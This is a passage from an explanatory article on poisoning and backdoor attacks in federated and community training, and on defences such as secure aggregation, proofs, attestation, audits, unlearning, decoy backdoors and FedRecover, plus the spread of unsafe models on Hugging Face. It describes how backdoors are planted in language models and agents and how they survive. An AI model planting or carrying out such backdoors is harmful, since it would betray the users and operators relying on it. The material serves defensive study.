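Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy, so the $500 attack did almost as much damage as the $20,000 one. But the cost grows with the size of the federation. An attacker would need 250 million fake phones to make up 20 per cent of a federation with a billion honest ones. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that apps such as Gboard can keep fakes out, and see the danger mainly in apps built on less secure third-party software. A small new app with open registration may therefore be at greater risk than a famous one.

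### What later tests found

Some later work supports the sceptics. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) tested data poisoning on models that detect spam and malware. With up to 5 per cent of clients poisoned, the loss of accuracy was negligible. With 40 per cent of clients affected and a quarter of each one's data poisoned, the loss was still minor.

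Other researchers have looked for attacks that work under realistic conditions. *BadSampler* (2024) tests a new attack within all the ranges that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed. In *XFED*'s simulation with 10,000 clients, plain averaging produced a nearly unusable model as the malicious share rose. But that paper tested shares of 1 per cent or more, which are at least 100 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for altered updates.

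*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent test of backdoors. The researchers simulated 100 clients with uneven data, different computing speeds and unreliable connections. In each round, the server picked ten clients at random and combined their updates by plain averaging. Between 1 and 10 per cent of clients were malicious, and they did not enlarge their updates. The researchers averaged the attack success rate over the last tenth of training to limit the effect of any single round.

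Backdoors still worked, but much less consistently than under ideal conditions:

- **Images and text:** Several attacks kept high success rates on CIFAR-10 and on two text datasets, IMDB and AGNews.
- **Texas100, a dataset of tabular records:** The edge-case backdoor stayed effective, while the distributed backdoor attack, Neurotoxin and model replacement did much worse. Model replacement normally depends on enlarged updates, so its poor result is unsurprising.
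- **Purchase100, another tabular dataset:** The distributed attack did well at one malicious share, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, which an operator would notice.

Having more malicious clients did not always help the attacker. The paper is an early version that omits results for attacks meant to ruin the model, and its simulation of 100 clients does not represent millions of phones well.

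Chen and colleagues consider it practical for 1 to 10 per cent of clients to be malicious, while Shejwalkar and colleagues put the limit at 0.01 per cent for attacks that alter updates. Much of the dispute over how serious poisoning is comes from this 100- to 1,000-fold difference. Nobody has published a measurement from a real federation that would settle it.

### No confirmed attack in these studies

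Shejwalkar, Mozaffari, Chen and their colleagues all used simulations, and none of them describes a confirmed poisoning attack on a working federation. Such attacks may be rare, or operators may not notice or report them. A company whose model reaches 80 per cent accuracy may never learn that it would have reached 85 per cent without an attack, and a backdoor would leave even less evidence.

### How secure aggregation hides an update

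Keeping data on the client does not fully protect privacy. Raj P V and colleagues describe attacks that use a model's parameters or outputs to work out whether a particular record was in the training data, or even reconstruct it. Secure aggregation protects individual updates by letting the server learn only their sum.

In the common version of this method, each pair of clients agrees on a random number called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds everything up. For client i, the masked update is

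**yᵢ = xᵢ + (masks shared with later clients) − (masks shared with earlier clients), modulo R**

where xᵢ is the real update and "modulo R" means that numbers wrap around at R, like the hours on a clock. Suppose R is 100, so that only the last two digits count. Clients A and B share the mask 40, A and C share 25, and B and C share 60:

| Client | Real update | Calculation | Number sent to the server |
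|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 + 40 + 25 | 68 |
| B | 5 | 5 − 40 + 60 | 25 |
| C | 2 | 2 − 25 − 60 = −83 | 17 |

The server adds 68, 25 and 17 to get 110, which wraps around to 10, the sum of 3, 5 and 2. Because the masks are random, each masked number is meaningless on its own. A real update contains many numbers, so each pair of clients agrees on a short secret seed and uses it to generate a list of masks.

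If C loses its connection, the server receives only 68 and 25, which add up to 93 instead of 8 because C's masks have not cancelled. To allow for this, the clients give each other pieces of their secrets before sending their updates. If enough clients stay connected, they can help the server rebuild and remove the missing masks.

Rebuilding the masks creates another risk if C was only slow. When its 17 arrives later, the server can remove those masks and recover C's update of 2. *Turbo-Aggregate* (2020) notes that a malicious server could cause this on purpose by falsely declaring that a client had dropped out. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) describes the solution, in which each client adds a second, private mask. The server may ask the other clients to help remove either a client's shared masks or its private one, and honest clients never help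 with both for the same client.

*Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) reports that one practical protocol, SecAgg, less than doubles communication. It still works if up to a third of the devices drop out, and it protects honest clients from an attacker who controls a third of the devices and can see everything on the server.

Each pair of clients shares a mask, so the number of shared masks grows quickly, from 4,950 for 100 clients to 499,500 for 1,000. A later protocol, SecAgg+, has each client share masks with only a few others. According to *DisAgg* (2026), this reduces the server's work from roughly N² to N log N for N clients.

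### Why most robust rules stop working

Suppose A is malicious and submits 50 instead of 3. With the same masks, the server receives 50 + 40 + 25 = 115, which wraps around to 15. This looks no more suspicious than the 68 an honest A would have sent, but the total is 57 instead of 10.

When updates are hidden, the server cannot measure the length of each one to clip it, sort the clients' values to find a median, or compute the distances that Krum needs. *SAFELearning* (2021) warns that full encryption of local models allows an attacker to submit any erroneous parameters. The server can still test the combined model, but it cannot trace a problem to the client that caused it. It can also clip the total, but one huge update would still determine which direction the model moves.

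Chen and colleagues list the features of 14 federated learning platforms. Seven offer secure aggregation, and only three (IBM FL, Alibaba's FedScope and Flower) offer a robust aggregation rule such as Krum. IBM FL and Flower offer both, but the two features may not work together. The list also doesn't show which features operators turn on.

An operator who leaves secure aggregation off can inspect every update, but clients must then trust the operator with information about their data. The following methods try to avoid this tradeoff.

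### Proofs that a hidden update is small enough

A client can prove that its update is within a size limit without revealing the update. It does this with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope: the server cannot see the value inside, and the client cannot change it later. The process is roughly as follows:

1. The client sends a commitment to each number in its update.
2. It sends a zero-knowledge proof that the committed numbers are within the limit.
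3. It masks the update and proves that it used the committed numbers and the correct masks. Without this step, a client could prove that a small update was acceptable and then send a huge one.
4. The server checks the proofs and excludes any client that fails.

*Armadillo* (2025) outlines an earlier protocol, ACORN-detect, that includes the proofs in steps 2 and 3. *RoFL* (2021) measured some of the overhead of this approach. With commitments, the server has to solve a mathematical problem to recover the final sum. This took 390 milliseconds for 262,000 weights and 464 milliseconds for 524,000. Checking the proofs took much longer, and *RoFL* describes the overhead as a significant limit on the size of the model. A language model with seven billion weights is more than 13,000 times the larger of those two sizes.

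The server can save work by checking only a random selection of weights. *RoFL* assumes that a successful attack must exceed the limit in at least 0.5 per cent of weights, and accepts a one in 100 million chance of missing it. The number of checks k must then satisfy

**(1 − 0.005)ᵏ ≤ 0.00000001**

which gives about 3,700 checks, or 1.4 per cent of a 262,000-weight model. The saving depends on the assumption about attackers. If an attacker could succeed by making only 100 weights too large, the same checks would miss the attack about a quarter of the time.

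Another approach uses two or more servers. The client splits each number in its update into random pieces, for example 3 into 71 and 32 (modulo 100), and sends one piece to each server. Neither piece reveals anything alone, but the servers can jointly check the size of the update. In *PRECAD* (2021), two servers detect a client that failed to clip its update, except with negligible probability. *PINE* (2023) presents another such check and notes that verifying long updates can require substantial extra communication. This approach protects privacy only if the servers do not share their pieces, so different organisations should run them.

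Collusion can also be a problem with a single server. The basic scheme in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* relies on the server to check the size of each update, so a dishonest server could let a colluding client's oversized update through. In an extension, the client must prove the size instead. Clients also sign their commitments, which stops an outsider from submitting an update in a real client's name.

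Even a perfect proof that each update is within a size limit gives only the protection of norm clipping, which did little in the FLPoison benchmark against attacks that train the model to give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. Proving that a rule such as the median was followed is harder, because the result depends on every client's update.

### Trusted hardware and attested clients

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that keeps data hidden even from the computer's owner. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the program running inside. A server could decrypt updates only in this area, apply Krum or another robust rule there, and release only the combined model. This avoids requiring a separate proof about every update. But clients have to trust the manufacturer, and a flaw in the hardware could expose their updates. Attacks that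 get past Krum on an ordinary server would also get past it here. Of the 14 platforms that Chen and colleagues list, only Huawei's MindSpore offers this kind of hardware protection.

Phones can use similar technology for attestation, in which a phone sends a signed statement that it is a real device running unmodified software. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention SafetyNet, an Android attestation service, as one of the obstacles an attacker would face. Attestation makes it much harder to run thousands of fake clients on one computer. If it also covers the training program, it makes it harder to alter an update.

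Attestation does not show that the training data is honest. Someone can type poisoned sentences into a genuine keyboard app on an unmodified phone, and the app will train on them. An attacker could also buy real phones, so attestation raises the cost of each malicious client but does not cap their number. It may exclude honest people with old phones or modified operating systems.

A hospital federation can check identities more thoroughly. It can require contracts, give each member a certificate and investigate if something goes wrong. These measures would deter most members from cheating, but would not stop a dishonest employee or an intruder who uses a hospital's valid certificate.

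### Combining updates in groups

The server can also divide clients into groups, use secure aggregation within each group, and apply a robust rule to the group averages. Suppose it divides 100 clients at random into ten groups of ten and takes the median of the ten averages. Five attackers would affect about four groups on average, leaving a majority clean. Ten attackers would affect six or seven, and the median could then fail. If the server could see all 100 updates, the median would tolerate 49 attackers.

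With groups of five, ten attackers would affect about eight of the 20 groups on average, so most groups would have no attacker. But smaller groups give clients less privacy. In a group of two, a client that learned the group's total could subtract its own update to find the other client's. The server also can't tell which member of a group sent a bad update, so it has to discard the honest members' updates too.

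Grouping adds little computation, because the server compares ten group averages instead of 100 updates and clients exchange masks with fewer partners. It therefore suits large models better than detailed proofs do, as long as there are few attackers.

### Training by an open community

In community training, volunteers or outside companies provide the computing power. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which a model's owner gives one training step at a time to one trainer. Unlike a federated server, the owner can check the trainers' work, because they receive the data for each step.

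"Absorption" means that honest training gradually removes a backdoor, as fine-tuning can. The researchers describe the contest with two numbers: how many malicious steps it takes to plant the backdoor, and how many honest steps it survives, written π. If each step is honest with probability q and malicious with probability p, and any malicious step fully restores a planted backdoor, the expected time to remove it is

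**(1 − q^(π + 1)) / (p · q^(π + 1)) steps**

In one set of experiments, planting a backdoor took about two malicious training steps, and removing it took 28 honest ones in a row. The average wait for such a run is about 180 steps if 10 per cent of trainers are malicious, but more than 500 million if half are. Relying on honest training alone is therefore not a practical way to remove backdoors when attackers are numerous.

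Seddik and colleagues added random audits. The owner checks 10 per cent of the steps, and each time it catches a malicious trainer, it reduces that trainer's weight in the random selection by a fifth. They tested this with 100 trainers, half of them malicious, on a ResNet-18 image classifier and CIFAR-10. After 10,000 steps, the results were:

| Setting | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images | Total time |
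|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption only | 99.5 per cent | 80.1 per cent | 185 seconds |
| Absorption and audits | 7.2 per cent | 80.1 per cent | 193 seconds |

The audits themselves added only 2.8 per cent to the training time. The result is promising against such a large malicious share, but it depends on several favourable conditions.

The audits need time to work. The researchers assumed that an audit detects 90 per cent of the malicious steps it checks, so the owner would catch about 9 per cent of all malicious steps. Over 1,000 steps, the owner would catch each malicious trainer less than once on average. In the paper's tests of that length, with half the trainers malicious, the attack kept nearly its full success. The defence also assumes that attackers do not know when training will end. If they did, they could poison the last few steps, leaving no time for absorption.

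The test used one small model and one simple trigger. The researchers simulated the audits, basing the audits' accuracy and cost on an earlier method. A trainer whose weight has been reduced might also return under a new name unless the owner checks identities.

Seddik and colleagues also rely on a trusted owner to choose trainers and carry out audits, and leave replacing that owner to future work. Without an owner, the participants would have to agree on whom to select and which results to accept. If each account had one vote, an attacker could create enough accounts to form a majority. The result therefore does not show that an open community can train safely without a trusted owner.

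### When the server is malicious

Robust aggregation protects an honest server from malicious clients, but an attacker who controls the server does not need to send poisoned updates. Raj P V and colleagues note that a malicious server can directly change the shared model and interfere with aggregation. It could ignore the clients' updates and send them a backdoored model.

Working inside the company that makes the app may be the most realistic way to gain large influence over a phone federation. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that anyone who can control more than 10 per cent of clients, such as an insider of this kind, could probably control the server too. They therefore exclude this case from their estimates, as most research on poisoning does.

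Secure aggregation limits what a malicious server can learn, but only if enough clients are honest. If the server fills nine of the ten places in a round with clients it controls, it can subtract their updates from the total to find the tenth. Clients can reduce this risk by taking part only if they can verify that most of the others are genuine.

Commitments can help clients check that the server added up their updates correctly. Anyone can combine the clients' published commitments into a commitment to the total, then compare it with the total the server announces. If the server adds a change of its own, the two will not match. This check does not expose poison already in the clients' updates, and it works only if the list of participating clients is genuine.

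A server could also send a harmful model to one client and a normal one to the rest. Clients can detect this by comparing hashes of the models they receive, ideally through a channel the server does not control. Ten hospitals could do this easily, and each could also test the new model on its own patient data before using it. A phone user can do neither without help, so the app's operator would have to publish the hashes and let outsiders check them.

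## What can be done once a poisoned model has spread?

A hub can delete a poisoned model from its servers, but it can't delete the copies that people have already downloaded. Other people may also have published versions that they compressed, fine-tuned or merged with another model. Each of those versions has its own repository, which stays online when the hub deletes the original.

Users sometimes restore a deleted model on purpose. After the model-sharing site Civitai banned image models that imitate real people, its users moved them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Those models were not poisoned, but people who do not know that a popular model has a backdoor could re-upload it in the same way.

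### What each kind of copy inherits

Converting or retraining a model normally writes new files, so the danger of a copy depends on where the attacker put the harm:

| Copy | Malicious code in the files | Poisoned chat template | Backdoor in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror or re-upload | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Compressed version | Usually disappears | Often remains | Usually remains |
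| Merged model | Usually disappears | Depends on which template the publisher keeps | May weaken |
| Fine-tuned model | Usually disappears, unless the publisher also copies the code | Often remains | May weaken |

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors that cause malicious behaviour only after someone compresses the model. Testing the original would not reveal them, so users need to test the compressed version they will run.

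### How far unsafe models travel

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database listed as unsafe in January 2026. The database covers code that runs when a file is opened, unsafe operations during use and malicious changes to the architecture. The researchers searched code on GitHub and in Hugging Face Spaces for the models' exact names, and looked for software packages built from the GitHub repositories they found. They also followed the tags that publishers use to name the model theirs is based on.

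| Where the models turned up | Unsafe models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1 per cent) | 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4 per cent) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned models | 136 (0.8 per cent) | 419 models |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9 per cent) | 1,239 Spaces |

Much of this spread came from four models, which were the starting point for 206 of the 419 fine-tuned models. One of the four, which classifies text as positive or negative, also appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces. Only four of its 24 fine-tuned versions had switched to safetensors.

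These numbers measure possible exposure, not infections. A program can contain a model's name without anyone loading the model, and the name that appeared most often belonged to a model that Hugging Face provides for automated tests. The unsafe labels come from scanners, which also flag harmless files. Nguyen and colleagues examined how some programs load the models and judged 553 of 554 relevant loading steps unsafe. But they count PyTorch calls that leave `weights_only` unset as unsafe. Recent versions of PyTorch handle these calls safely, so fewer of the steps are probably dangerous on up-to-date machines.

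The search also missed private code, other hubs and any fine-tuned model whose publisher left out the tag. It did not cover data poisoning, so it shows the routes by which a backdoor in the weights could spread, but not how often one has.

None of the recurring code patterns that the researchers found checked a hash or signature. They point out that developers of ordinary software can use tools such as pip-audit to compare a project's components with a list of known flaws. Nguyen and colleagues propose similar records for models, so that a warning about one model would also reach users of its descendants. They also suggest that the download function should display warnings about unsafe models, which would reach people who never see the hub's web page.

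### How quickly Hugging Face removes models

| Case | Source | Time online before the report | Time from report to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT, 2023 | Huynh and Hardouin | Not given | Not given |
| Two malicious PyTorch models, January 2025 | ReversingLabs | Not given | Less than 24 hours |
| Fake Qwen2 model, March 2026 | *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* | Three days | Not given |
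| Fake Privacy Filter, May 2026 | HiddenLayer | Not given | About a day at most |
| Two GGUF models armed by an update, November 2026 | Düzgün and 黃 | One day in their malicious form | Up to two days |

Where the times are known, Hugging Face removed models within about two days of a report, but finding them can take longer. The six repositories related to the fake Privacy Filter had been online for 13 days when HiddenLayer found the fake. Somebody noticed all five cases, so they do not show how long an undiscovered model stays online.

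Even when a hub removes a poisoned model quickly, downloaded copies remain. People had downloaded PoisonGPT over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. A hub could help those who downloaded a model by leaving a notice at its old address that explains the problem and lists the hashes of the removed files. Companies could then search their own storage for matching files.

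### Responding to malicious code

Deleting a malicious file does not undo what it did when it ran. heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* warned that anyone who had run the fake Privacy Filter on Windows should consider the computer infected, even though the repository was gone. HiddenLayer's advice amounts to these steps:

1. Isolate the computer from the network, and do not log in to anything from it.
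2. Erase it and reinstall the operating system instead of trying to remove the malware.
3. Using a clean device, replace every password, access key and token that was stored on the computer, and end all browser sessions. A thief with a stolen session cookie may not need a password or a second login code.
4. Move any cryptocurrency to a new wallet created on a clean device.
5. Search past network records for other computers that contacted the attacker's servers.

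Reinstalling is safer than cleaning because this malware set Windows' built-in antivirus to ignore it and later deleted some of its own traces. So a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that the computer is clean.

People who only downloaded the files do not need to do all this. At first, users of a model with a poisoned chat template only need to replace the template and find out whether they or an AI agent ran any command the model produced. If so, they should treat the computer as infected.

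### Responding to a backdoor in the weights

If a model has a backdoor, its owner needs to find every system that uses the model or one of its descendants, and then replace or repair the model in each system. If the model could run commands, the owner should also check what it did.

Replacing a poisoned model is safer than repairing it when a clean model is available. A company that kept its fine-tuning data can repeat the fine-tuning on a clean base model. Repair makes more sense if no good substitute exists or if retraining would cost too much.

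#### Further training and pruning

The simplest repair is more training on clean examples, but part of the backdoor often survives. Zhan and colleagues found that even fine-tuning their seven-billion-weight agent for longer on the same data did not remove its backdoor. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports a similar result for a backdoor triggered by the input's length. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to classify news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40 per cent of the time, and the model classified news almost as accurately as a clean one.

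Pruning removes parts of the network that the backdoor may depend on. *Revocable Backdoor for Deep Model Trading* (2024) describes Fine-Pruning, which runs the model on clean inputs, deletes the neurons that stay inactive and then fine-tunes what is left. This can work if some neurons respond only to the trigger, as in the BadNets traffic-sign network, but it is less likely to work if the backdoor uses neurons that are also needed for clean inputs.

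A cruder kind of pruning deletes the weights closest to zero. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested this on a model that finds documents for an AI search agent. Before any repair, the agent's answers scored 54 out of 100 for quality on normal questions and 26 on triggered ones. Clean fine-tuning, with or without first deleting 30 per cent of the weights, left a large gap between the two scores, and training for longer did not reliably narrow it.

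#### Unlearning a known trigger

An owner who knows the trigger can train the model to ignore it. The loss is almost the same as the attacker's:

**U(θ) = C(θ) + λ · mean of −log p(y | x + t)**

C is the clean loss, and the second term now rewards the correct output y on triggered inputs instead of the attacker's output a.

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) suggests that using real triggered examples to repair a model makes the repair much more likely to last. The researchers trained repaired models a little more, and the backdoor returned within a few epochs (passes through the training data) in those repaired by existing methods, but not in those repaired with real triggered examples and correct labels. Anyone who catches a backdoor in action therefore has good reason to save the input that set it off.

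#### Planting a decoy

An owner who suspects a backdoor but does not know its trigger can plant a second, harmless backdoor and then unlearn it, in the hope of removing the first one too.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing one backdoor affects others. They unlearned one backdoor at a time in six language models that had up to eight each. In the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1, unlearning a backdoor that made the model switch to German also suppressed one that made it switch to French. Clean training of the same kind, without triggers, did not have this effect. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of others.

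The researchers explain this by comparing how two removals change the model:

**distance = Σ over parts of the model of |change from removal 1 − change from removal 2|**

Each change is the average shift in that part's activations on inputs with the trigger. When the distance is small, removing one backdoor tends to remove the other. But an owner can't calculate the distance for an unknown backdoor, because doing so requires the trigger.

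Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested the complete decoy method on an agent with eight billion weights. Planting the decoy was enough to erase about 56 per cent of the original backdoors across 115 experiments. In some of the other cases, the original trigger began to set off the decoy's behaviour, which is a good reason to make that behaviour harmless. (The paper also lists 44 backdoors that survived, which would be 38 per cent of 115, so its figures do not quite agree.)

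The researchers then unlearned the decoy in 40 runs, and the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5 per cent in 35 of them. The method worked better when they trained the agent to carry on with the user's task (21 of 22 runs) than when they trained it to point out the trigger and refuse (14 of 18). Traces of the original trigger remained in the model's activations even when it behaved normally.

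*BackFlush* (2026) also reports that adding and then removing extra data eliminates existing backdoors, though one version made the model less useful. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, however, the decoy disappeared completely while the original backdoor remained. The decoy method is therefore worth trying when the model cannot be replaced, but the owner cannot directly test whether it has removed a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

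### Recovering a federated model

The operator of a federated server can block a malicious client, but the poison the client has already sent stays in the model. The operator could go back to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved earlier in training. If the client first took part in round 120 and the server saved a copy in round 100, that copy contains nothing from the client. Going back to it also loses everything the model has learned since round 100.

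*FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) points out that the server usually does not know when the attack began. Detection methods need many updates to identify an attacker, so the model is often poisoned before they succeed. If the attacker took part from the start, the safest option is to exclude it and retrain from scratch, which is a heavy burden for phones and other small devices.

FedRecover reduces this burden by estimating most of the updates. During normal training, the server stores the shared model and every client's update in each round. After someone identifies the malicious clients, the server starts again without them. For each remaining client it calculates

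**new gradient ≈ old gradient + H · (new weights − old weights)**

Clients in this system send gradients, and H is an estimate of how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. Suppose a client sent a gradient of 0.30 when a weight was 0.80. If H is 0.5 and the weight is now 0.60, the server estimates the new gradient as 0.30 + 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.80) = 0.20, without contacting the client.

Small errors in the estimates can build up, so the server still collects real updates from clients in the first and last rounds, at regular intervals in between, and whenever an estimate is suspiciously large. In a test on handwritten digits, 40 malicious clients planted a backdoor that worked every time. FedRecover and full retraining both reduced its success rate to 1 per cent, but FedRecover required 88 per cent less work from the clients on average.

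Storage can be a problem for large models. With 100 clients and 1,000 rounds, the server would store 100,000 updates. These would take up about 1,400 terabytes for a model with seven billion weights at two bytes each, but only about 3.4 terabytes if clients train an adapter with 16.8 million weights. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* proposes a recovery method that keeps only a fixed number of recent rounds. This saves space but probably helps less against an attack that began before the oldest stored round.

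Recovery also gives undetected attackers another chance, because the server again asks clients for real updates. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (2025) found that FedRecover withstood an ordinary attack during recovery, but not one designed for that phase. The paper proposes a more resistant version that filters updates during recovery. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) presents another method, which it describes as effective and efficient.

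#### Why secure aggregation can hide the culprit

FedRecover cannot work with ordinary secure aggregation, because the server never sees the individual updates it would need to store. The server also cannot tell which client sent a harmful update or subtract that update from the total.

Investigators can sometimes narrow the search for the attacker by comparing the lists of participants from the poisoned rounds. Suppose the server picks ten of 100 clients at random each round, and investigators know that a single attacker poisoned three rounds. The chance that a given honest client took part in all three is 0.1³, or one in 1,000, so the attacker is probably the only client on all three lists. This doesn't help in a federation of ten hospitals that all take part in every round, because the lists are identical.

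### Tracing a poisoned model back to its source

Suppose ten hospitals fine-tune an open language model together for 200 rounds, with secure aggregation, and publish the result on a hub. Another publisher compresses it, and a clinic downloads the compressed version and fine-tunes it to summarise letters. Months later, a pharmacist notices that the summaries leave out drug allergies whenever a letter mentions a particular ward.

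1. The clinic stops using the model and saves the letters that caused the fault. Its bill of materials identifies the exact version it downloaded. That version makes the same mistake, so the clinic's own fine-tuning did not cause it.
2. The compressed model's page names the hospitals' model as its source. The hospitals' model also has the fault, but the open model they started from does not, so the fault arose during the federated training.
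3. The hospitals test their saved checkpoints on the clinic's letters. The model leaves out the allergy in 1 per cent of cases at round 100 and in 70 per cent at round 120, so the attack probably took place between those rounds.
4. All ten hospitals took part in every one of those rounds, and secure aggregation hid their updates. The investigation can go no further unless the hospitals kept additional evidence.
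5. If each hospital had made a binding commitment to its updates and kept copies, an independent auditor could now ask to see them. A hospital could refuse, but it could not pass off a different update as the original. Even a clearly harmful update would not prove that the hospital was dishonest, because an intruder or a poisoned public dataset could have caused it.

Meanwhile, the hospitals ask the hub to remove the model and contact the publishers of its descendants. The publishers can use the trigger to test their own versions and unlearn the backdoor. The hospitals should share the trigger privately at first, since anyone who knows it can exploit the copies still in use.

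The hospitals could return to the model from round 100, but they do not know which client to exclude. Before they resume training, they need a way to check individual updates, or the same client could poison the model again.

A complete investigation would need these records:

| Record | Who keeps it | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials and file hashes | The clinic | Which systems use the model |
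| Inputs that caused the fault | The clinic | What the trigger is, and which other copies respond to it |
| Source model, and details of any compression, merging or fine-tuning | Every publisher | How each version descends from the others |
| A copy of the starting model | The federation | Whether the backdoor was there before federated training |
| Dated checkpoints | The federation | When the backdoor appeared |
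| Participants in each round, with verified identities | The federation | Which clients could have planted it |
| Individual updates, or commitments to updates that clients store | The server or the clients | Which client sent the poison |
| Sources of local training data, and access logs | Each client | Whether the poison came from the client, an intruder or outside data |

Stored updates can reveal information about patients, so the hospitals may want to delete them after a fixed period. If they discovered a backdoor after deleting them, they could still find out when it appeared but probably not which hospital it came from.
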